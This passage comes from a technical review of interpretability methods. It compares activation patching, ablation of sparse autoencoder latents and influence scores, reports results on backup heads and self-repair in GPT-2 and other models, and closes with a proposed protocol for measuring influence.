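The interaction can substantially change which heads look important. The researchers ranked all heads by noising and by denoising, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ in one word, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three different names. Using three different names in GPT-2 medium lowered the correlation to 0.15. On a task about comparing years, it fell to 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL.

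The main Name Mover, head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9), had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.58 logits. Its noising effect was only 0.29, because the interaction was −2.28. The two effects average 1.43, which is also the head's Banzhaf and Shapley value when the bypass counts as one unit. Four Backup Name Movers that behave like the main ones ranked 4th to 12th by denoising but 15th to 128th by noising.

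Denoising missed other heads. All nine heads that detect and pass on the repetition ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising, because their information has no effect unless later heads are working normally. Both failures match those expected from the OR and AND gates.

The size of the interaction depends on how much the component changes, how much the bypass changes, and how nonlinear the later computation is between the two prompts. If that computation is linear, the interaction is zero. This explains why nearly identical prompts produce nearly identical rankings. Such prompts are not always preferable, though. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped only the names, the noising ranking placed all four induction heads, which belong to the group that detects repetition, outside the top 26. Both prompts contained the repetition, so patching could not isolate it.

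Artificial benchmarks may hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that are compiled from short programs and have separate directions for each variable. For 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interactions between a component and its bypass.

### Interactions in sets of units

Scores for individual units do not determine what happens when several are ablated together. The loss from ablating a set is the sum of the individual losses plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more units. The term for a pair is

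interaction(A, B) = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B).

For larger sets, inclusion-exclusion subtracts the terms for all smaller subsets from the joint loss. A positive term for a pair indicates redundancy here, which is the opposite of the sign convention for a component and its bypass.

In g, ablating any one unit of the intact model leaves the output unchanged. Ablating C together with either A or B turns the output off, so those two pairs each have an interaction of 1, while A and B have an interaction of 0. Ablating all three also lowers the output by 1, so the three-way term is −1. Without it, the sum of the terms would count the lost output twice. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms, far too many to calculate one by one.

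Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large interaction between the IOI circuit and the rest of GPT-2 small's heads. Replacing the activations of the 26 circuit heads with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Doing the same to the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but doing it to all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted, so replacing their activations too raises the logit difference by 1.08.

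Influence and the Banzhaf value differ here on real measurements. If the circuit and the other heads count as two units, the effects of the other heads are 1.44 and −1.08. These effects average to a Banzhaf value of 0.18, but their root mean square, which determines influence, is 1.27.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ablating and restoring ten IOI heads. They measured the effect of restoring each head while the other nine stayed ablated, then compared it with the head's effects in the best and worst contexts, where a context is a choice of which other heads to ablate. Restoring head 10.0 alone lowered the logit difference by 0.24, but restoring it in its best context raised the difference by 0.78. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 had little effect alone but raised the difference by about 0.5 and 0.4 in their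 best contexts. The best context is one of 512, so these figures show that a head can matter but not how often it does. Influence would measure how large a head's effects are across all 512 contexts, and it could be calculated exactly from the same 1,024 outputs.

Pairwise scores can also miss interactions among three units. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for the XOR of three random bits, where they mask a bit by replacing it with another random one. Knowing only two of the bits gives no information about the XOR, so some standard pairwise measures give every pair a score of zero. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as if it were pairwise. Influence gives each bit a nonzero score, as it does for any parity, but it doesn't show that the three bits act as a group.

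### Backups and self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of an ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated GPT-2 small's three main Name Mover heads. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

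A perfectly dormant backup is indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit in the intact model, since both may have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate every candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main units, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This takes two runs per candidate, plus two runs shared by all candidates.

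The researchers tested how well the ranking separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance. Single-head ablation scored 0.60 and conditional ablation scored 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage lowered the score to 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the model. To check that the selected heads caused the repair, the researchers removed the main heads while holding the top eight candidates at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

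The method was less successful elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads, its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with directly measured repair. A researcher also has to choose the main units in advance. Influence doesn't require this choice, because random masks sometimes remove the main units. If a fair coin flip decides whether each head is kept, all three main Name Movers are absent in one mask out of eight. But if the three main heads and eight backups were exact copies in an OR gate, each would have an influence of only 1/1,024.

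Real backups are usually less complete than this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so single ablation would still detect the other 30 per cent. The heads labelled as backups also don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four that most resemble Name Movers had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated. The effect of another, head 10.2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were ablated. A negative interaction between a head and the rest of the model therefore shows that the head is redundant with something, but doesn't identify which components are involved.

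### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify the connections in a circuit by comparing the results of noising and denoising. They add the ADDER gate to the AND and OR gates. Each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately, so patching in either direction detects it. They label a connection AND if it appears only under noising, OR if only under denoising, and ADDER if under both.

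They checked the gate labels on the IOI task by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. Most OR gates joined heads with the same function, whereas AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. This is consistent with OR gates representing backups and AND gates successive steps.

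Existing search methods often find only one connection of an OR gate. They test connections in turn and permanently remove any that seem unnecessary. Removing the first input of a two-input OR gate has no effect, so the search discards it. Removing the second then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps it. The input that survives depends only on the order of testing. When Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising, repeated searches gave more consistent circuits. Removing these circuits also damaged the behaviour more than removing circuits with the same number of connections found by noising alone.

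The labels are less reliable when gates feed into other gates. In g, noising finds nothing and denoising finds only C, so testing the units individually would label C as OR and leave out A and B. For this reason, Chen and colleagues analyze only gates that connect directly to the output. The proportions of the three gate types also depend on the search method as well as the network.

### Does an effect carry over?

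Researchers explaining circuits often measure the effect of patching one head, then assume that effect would be the same if another head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one head at a time can fail to test this assumption.

Suppose head A feeds head B, with outputs summarised by the numbers a and b, and B responds according to b = ma + c. Patching A moves both numbers along this line. Patching B leaves a at its clean value a₀. The product

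(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is zero in every state that either experiment reaches. Two theories of the output that differ by a multiple of this product therefore make the same predictions for every single-head patch, but different predictions when a researcher sets both heads independently.

In trained models, B does not follow the line exactly, so single-head patches provide some evidence about this term. Kadu and colleagues measured how much evidence separate patches provide, using 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in which they patched the outputs of attention layers. In 171 of those runs, the mean square of the term was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together than when they patched them separately. Separate patches are therefore a weak test for the interaction, though the interaction itself may still be small.

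The researchers then directly measured an interaction on the connection from S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers in the IOI circuit. They set the outputs of both heads and checked whether changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect. In the median run, the effect shifted by an average of only 2.62 per cent of its typical size over 256 combinations, though the largest shift within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. A replication on 24 new prompts met the researchers' criteria for a small shift in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were too small to measure reliably.

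This small shift is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found. S-Inhibition heads affect the Name Mover mainly by changing where it attends, and Kadu and colleagues excluded this effect by fixing the Name Mover's output. Their result shows that the later layers add the two outputs almost linearly. An estimate of influence would also depend on whether one fixes later heads or lets them respond.

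### Ablation as a dose

The theory so far treats each unit as either kept or replaced. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, instead place every replacement value r on a continuous scale. For a unit with activation a on the clean prompt and a′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, the dose coordinate is

λ = 2(r − m)/(a − a′), where m = (a + a′)/2.

On this scale, the clean value is +1, the value from the opposite prompt is −1, and their midpoint is 0. If the clean activation is 3 and the opposite prompt's is 1, zero ablation moves the unit to −2, beyond the value either prompt produces. Replacing the activation with a dataset mean of 2.2 moves it to 0.2. Because these positions depend on the unit's two activations, the same method can be a mild intervention for one unit and an extreme one for another.

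Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers changed these core neurons by different doses and measured the effects of 81 later directions, mostly individual neurons. For 68 of them, the effect depended on the dose approximately as

effect(λ) = baseline + γλ.

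Of these, 52 had a negative slope γ, which makes them counterweights to the core neurons. The lines also predicted the effects at intermediate doses not used in the fit, with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range.

This suggests that self-repair may come from counterweights rather than dormant backups. A dormant backup should stay inactive until the main signal is lost, then switch on. A counterweight already opposes the main signal in the intact model, and its opposition weakens in proportion as the signal shrinks. Comparing only the intact and ablated models cannot distinguish the two, because a linear response and a step response can both fit two measurements. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

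This explanation still involves an interaction. The counterweight's effect is baseline + γ when the core neuron is clean and baseline − γ when it has the opposite value, so the two effects differ by 2γ. If they were −2 and +2, the Banzhaf value would be 0, but the influence would be 1. Ahmad and colleagues selected the later directions because those directions write words related to truth or falsehood, and they tested only one kind of question in these four models, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other directions, questions or models. The linear rule also fails beyond the natural range of activations, where effects level off.

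### What patching does better

Patching preserves the size and direction of an effect. Influence loses the direction, and for a yes/no output it also counts a change that barely crosses the threshold the same as a much larger one.

Patching can also measure a more specific effect than influence can. In the earlier Colosseum example, we can isolate either the landmark or the language by choosing the second prompt, whereas influence under zero ablation would mix the two.

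Activation patching also takes far fewer runs. Testing 32 latents by noising takes 32 patched runs, compared with up to 590,000 pairs of runs to estimate each latent's influence to within 0.01. If the latents' effects simply add up, the extra runs are unnecessary, because V then has the same slope everywhere, and noising, denoising, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value all give the same result. Ma and colleagues found mostly additive effects among 16 active latents, which suggests that additivity is often a good approximation at a single layer, though it is a poor one for the Name Movers.

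A single patch also leaves most of the model in a state that a real prompt produces, while fair-coin masks replace half the units. Part of this advantage comes from the replacement value, and influence could share that part by using corrupted activations instead of zeros, as patching does. Another option is optimal ablation, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes as replacing an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss.

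The table below compares the methods for n units. The redundancy column gives each unit's score in an OR of ten units, and the conjunction column gives its score in an AND of ten. Both functions output 0 or 1.

| Method | Question answered | Cost | Redundancy (OR of ten) | Conjunction (AND of ten) | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Does the clean run need this unit? | One run per unit | 0 | 1 | Clean run with one unit changed |
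| Denoising | Can this unit restore the behaviour alone? | One run per unit | 1 | 0 | Corrupted run with one unit changed |
| Attribution patching | What would noising do if the output responded linearly? | Two forward passes and one backward pass in total | Usually near 0 | Near 1 only if the response is close to linear | Only natural runs |
| Conditional ablation | Does this unit matter more after a chosen set is removed? | Two runs per unit | Detects a copy only if the chosen set contains the other nine | Score falls instead of rising | Depends on the size of the chosen set |
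| Influence, keep-rate 0.5 | How often does this unit matter across random combinations? | Up to thousands of pairs per unit | 1/512 | 1/512 | Half the units changed on average |
| Influence, keep-rate 0.9 | How often does it matter when most units are present? | Up to thousands of pairs per unit | 0.000000001 | 0.39 | One unit in ten changed on average |
| Shapley value | What is its average effect over all keep-rates? | Similar to influence | 1/10 | 1/10 | Ranges from none to all units changed |

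## Ablation experiments on sparse autoencoder latents

Influence could be more informative than single ablations, depending on two properties of a model's latents. If a few latents have much larger effects than the rest, a ranking can pick them out. If a latent's effect also depends on which others are present, ablating latents one at a time may produce the wrong ranking. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence about these properties.

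### How effects spread over latents

The most complete set of single ablations comes from biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on data from about 100 million cells, with genes as tokens. The SAE at layer 5 has 4,608 latents, of which 4,065 fired often enough to test. Kendiukhov set each of these to zero in 20 cells and counted how many latents at layers 6, 11 and 17 changed. A change counted as an edge if it was larger than half a standard deviation and consistent across cells.

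The effects were uneven, but a few latents did not dominate. The median latent had 284 edges, and only eight latents had none. Seventy-two latents (1.8 per cent), the hubs, had more than 1,000 edges each, with a maximum of 2,138. The published counts imply that the hubs together accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the 1.39 million edges, so the average hub had three to four times as many edges as the average latent.

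An edge shows that a later latent changed, but not whether the model's output changed. Kendiukhov also compared each ablation only with the unmodified run, so it is unclear how many edges would appear after removing a random direction of the same size. In a separate experiment, multiplying one latent's activation by five moved the model's output towards or away from the profile of a mature cell by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in cosine similarity. That experiment covered just 14 latents, chosen because they fire more strongly in mature cells.

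Having a biological label did not predict whether a latent was a hub. Eight of the top 20 hubs (40 per cent) had no label, compared with 46 per cent of all the latents tested. An earlier study of the same model traced only 30 latents per layer, chosen for their clear labels, and would have missed these eight. Similarly, in the binned ablations of binary latents, interpretability scores were poor predictors of effects on the loss.

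### What joint ablations say about redundancy

Kendiukhov then ablated latents in threes. Each of eight triplets contained one latent from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, with the same or related labels. For 200 cells, the experiment covered all seven ways of ablating one, two or three of them, and measured the effect d on latents at layer 17. The main result is the ratio

R = |d(A, B and C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

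which compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. It averaged 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. An earlier experiment on 20 pairs had given 0.74. Of 5,000 affected targets, 94.1 per cent changed by less than the sum and 5.8 per cent by about the sum. Only seven targets, or 0.14 per cent, changed by more.

Kendiukhov interprets the low ratios as redundancy, and the near absence of larger joint effects as evidence that the model has no logic gates that need several latents at once. Simple gates suggest the opposite. Suppose a target latent has activation 1 in the intact model and can fall to 0:

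| How the target depends on A, B and C | Loss from ablating one | Loss from ablating all three | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs all three (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| It adds up three equal contributions | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| It needs any one of them (OR) | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

AND-like latents, which work only together, produce a low ratio because ablating any one of them has the same effect as ablating them all. Latents that back each other up produce a ratio above 1. The 0.14 per cent figure is therefore evidence against backups in these triplets, while the ratio of 0.59 is compatible with AND-like latents.

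A low ratio can have other causes. If the latent at layer 0 acts through the one at layer 5, ablating either removes the same effect, and the sum counts that effect twice. Effects with opposite signs also lower the ratio. Suppose three latents change a target by 3, −1 and −1, and their effects add up. The joint change is 1 and the sum of the absolute changes is 5, so the ratio is 0.2 without any interaction.

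The choice of triplets also limits the result. Seven of the eight used latents from a single pathway (three in vesicle transport, two in mitosis and two in metabolism). The eighth combined DNA repair with mitosis and accounted for four of the seven targets whose joint change exceeded the sum of the individual changes. One triplet is too few to show whether latents from different pathways compensate for each other more often than latents from the same pathway.

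If backups are as rare elsewhere, single ablations will seldom miss an important latent, so measuring influence will identify few additional ones. Summing the effects of single ablations would still give a poor estimate of the effect of ablating the latents together. Ma and colleagues found much smaller departures from additivity, but they ablated latents in one layer and measured logits. Dependence between layers may explain some of the difference.

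### Do top-ranked latents beat random ones?

A ranking of latents is useful only if ablating the top ones has a larger effect than ablating the same number at random. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026), the effect was mostly no larger. A hierarchical reasoning model solves a puzzle by repeatedly updating two internal states, one fast and one slow, instead of writing out its reasoning. Rodrigues and Kang trained SAEs on these states and ranked the latents by the size of their activations. They then compared zeroing the top 50 latents with zeroing 50 random ones. The table gives the change in percentage points from the unmodified model.

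| Task | Measure | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Correct cells | −3.63 | −3.42 |
| Maze | Valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | Correct coloured cells | +1.27 | +1.28 |

None of the differences between top and random sets is statistically significant. Ablating the top set caused a larger drop on Sudoku than ablating a random set when the sets had 16 latents (3.08 points against 2.13), but not when they had 32, 50 or 64. By comparison, zeroing the entire slow state at every step caused a drop of 19.3 points.

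Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the model's computation is spread over its states, with no small set of dominant latents. Their procedure allows a simpler explanation. They replaced the state with the SAE's reconstruction, apparently without adding back the reconstruction error, and compared the result with the unmodified model. If so, any damage from the missing error would be the same for both sets of latents.

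The firing rates make this more likely. Of the 2,048 latents in Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku dictionary, 704 never fired and another 1,095 fired less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A random 50 would include only about six that fired more often. It would be surprising if removing those six did as much harm as removing the 50 with the largest activations. In a model they retrained with a different gradient method, the two losses were 29.64 and 29.63 points, which also suggests a shared cause. Running the model on the full reconstruction, with nothing ablated, would settle the question.

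Even if the reconstruction error plays no part, the experiment ranks latents only by activation size, which is a property of the latent and its input rather than a measure of the latent's effect. Ranking latents by effect might still reveal a dominant set.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ranks latents by estimated effect and keeps the error term. It uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, with 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the method estimates every latent's patching effect by integrated gradients and selects the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consists of the latents selected in at least half of the examples. Circuits contain 226 latents on average.

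On four of six tasks, ablating the circuit did far more damage than ablating a random set of latents of the same size. The four tasks were addition, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions, and the extra loss was 57 to 75 per cent of the model's original accuracy. A good ranking of latents can therefore beat chance by a wide margin. The circuits were also fairly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit removed all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent on the other three, while ablating another task's circuit removed 26 to 31 per cent.

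However, the top latents varied between examples. On average, the shared circuit covered 17.3 per cent of an example's top latents. The figure was 41 per cent for addition but 2 to 5 per cent for Boolean logic and the science questions. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main component of a transformer layer), the figure was at least 91 per cent on every task.

In the name-completion task IOI, ablating the 256 latents that the examples shared left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each example's own top 10 per cent of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. The paper concludes that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples. The second ablation removes over a thousand latents per example and was not compared with ablating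 a random set, so it does not show that a few latents decide the name. The results suggest that researchers should estimate influence separately for each prompt, since an average could hide latents that are decisive on only a few prompts.

Keeping the error term also has a drawback, because the error's effects cannot be attributed to any latent. In these SAEs, the error ranged from 6 per cent of the variance at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22.

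### Important latents that probes miss

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* tests how well rankings based on recorded activations predict the effects of interventions. It first selects latents with FDFI, a statistical test of feature importance, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. For each latent, it fits a linear probe that predicts the answer's log-probability from the latent's score at the final token. It then compares the change the probe implies for zero ablation with a gradient estimate of the actual effect.

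The table gives the share of selected latents for which the probe implied a change of at most 0.001 standard deviations but the gradient estimate was larger.

| Model | Latent–task pairs | Share that looked negligible to the probe but not to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 37.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 4.3% |

The Llama figure represents a single latent. The threshold is also very low, so a latent in this group may have only a small effect. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, almost all of the missed latents never fired at the final token, the only position the probe uses. This restriction therefore explains most of the mismatch. A probe that averaged over all positions avoided most of it, although it still overstated the effects.

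Ablations supported the gradient estimates. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent. Predictions of zero counted as wrong. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was a quarter as large.

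The paper writes the gap between the probe and the gradient as an exact sum of three terms. One comes from curvature, because a straight line fitted across prompts can have a different slope from the model's average local response. Another arises when the probe's score varies with something the ablation doesn't change. For example, if two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first implies an effect of 1, but editing the first does nothing. The third matters most for rare latents, because ablation changes the activation only on prompts where the latent fires, and the model may be unusually sensitive on those prompts.

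More data of the same kind might not help. The paper proves that no correlation or probe can determine the effect of an edit in a direction along which the recorded activation vectors never vary. Two latents that always fire together are one case of this limit.

The gradient is a strong alternative to influence for choosing latents to ablate. Each method was used to select up to ten latents per task, which were then ablated together on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient on every task in every model. They also had larger effects on average than sets chosen by FDFI in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

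### Latents that match a feature but never fire for it

A latent can also point in a feature's direction without playing any part in the model's response to that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests this in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with k = 4 and a poor one with k = 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the most similar direction and presented 500 inputs that contained only that feature. Bal classed a latent as inert if it never fired on these inputs, since ablating it could then change nothing.

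In the poor SAE, 17 of all 22 matches had inert latents, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The abstract nevertheless gives the inert share as up to 77 per cent of the features that pass the test. In a second run, which is fully reproducible and gives a fairer picture, 3 of 18 recovered features had an inert latent in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one.

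The inert matches in the second run were among the closest, with similarities of up to 0.9998. In each case, the SAE had learned one latent for two features that pointed in opposite directions. Because an activation cannot be negative, the latent fired for one feature and never for the other. Forcing it to a negative value did produce the second feature, and affected that feature 143 to 310 times as much as it affected the others on average. Ablating a latent can therefore have no effect on a feature even when steering with it has a large one.

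Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a matching latent even at a similarity of 0.5, and one of the seven latents was inert. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often matching latents are inert. The matching may also be unreliable, since one latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

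An ablation effect of zero can mean that a latent was off or that it was on and made no difference. Reporting how often each latent fires distinguishes these cases and takes almost no extra work.

### A proposed protocol for measuring influence

The following protocol combines steps from these experiments with the sampling methods described earlier. It is a proposal, not a published result.

1. **Fix the setting.** Choose a prompt, a layer, a token position and an output, such as a logit difference and its sign. Compute the latent activations zᵢ and the reconstruction error e.
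2. **List the active latents.** Under zero ablation, all others have zero influence on this prompt. For a set S of latents to keep, replace the activation vector with c + e + Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over S. If S contains every active latent, this gives back the original vector exactly.
3. **Ablate all of them once.** If the answer survives, the error or the other token positions are enough to produce it, and another layer or position may be a better choice.
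4. **Draw random masks at several keep-rates,** for example 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. With 100 active latents, these remove an average of 50, 10, 5 and 1.
5. **Check for additivity.** Fit one separate effect per latent to the logit differences and test the fit on new masks. If it explains nearly all the variance, influence will rank the latents almost as their Banzhaf values do, and there is little reason to continue.
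6. **Estimate the influences.** Use paired flips, or fit boosted trees to the masks as ProxySPEX does. With a fitted function, the flips need no further runs of the model, at any keep-rate that the masks cover.
7. **Test the ranking on joint ablations.** Ablate the top 5, 10 and 20 latents together and measure the change in output. Do the same for rankings by single ablation, gradient and activation size, and for 200 random sets of active latents at each size.

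The random sets in the last step should remove about as much of the activation vector as the ranked sets, because larger edits tend to do more damage regardless of which latents they remove. The exact combinations tested will almost never have appeared among the random masks, so the rankings cannot have been fitted to them.

The table assumes 100 active latents, which is realistic for a single token because the Gemma Scope SAEs described above have about that many active at each layer. It gives the computing time for one prompt and one keep-rate, at 1,000 runs a second. The rows for paired flips use the earlier sampling formula for a yes/no output, with 95 per cent confidence that all 100 estimates are within the stated error.

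| Method | Random masks | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablations | none | 101 | 0.1 seconds |
| Sparse fit, 8n · log₂(n) masks | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5 seconds |
| Paired flips, error 0.05 | 1,659 | 168,000 | 3 minutes |
| Paired flips, error 0.01 | 41,471 | 4.2 million | 70 minutes |

For 100 prompts and four keep-rates, the sparse fit would take about 35 minutes. Paired flips would take 19 hours at an error of 0.05 and 19 days at 0.01. The joint ablations add only about 600 runs per prompt. The sparse fit has no guaranteed accuracy, so a researcher could check it against an exact calculation for 16 of the latents, holding the rest fixed.

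Caching makes these speeds easier to reach. If the masks affect only the last token, the earlier layers and tokens stay the same, so the model recomputes only the later layers at that position. Kendiukhov cut the Geneformer experiment from about 20 days to 17.7 hours by storing the unmodified runs.

Influence would be worth the extra runs only if the sets it selects do more damage when ablated than the sets selected by single ablation or gradients. IOI would be a good first test because single-head noising badly underestimates the importance of the main Name Mover on that task. Subject-verb agreement would be a useful contrast because Ma and colleagues found that separate effects explain almost all of the variance on that task in Mistral-7B.
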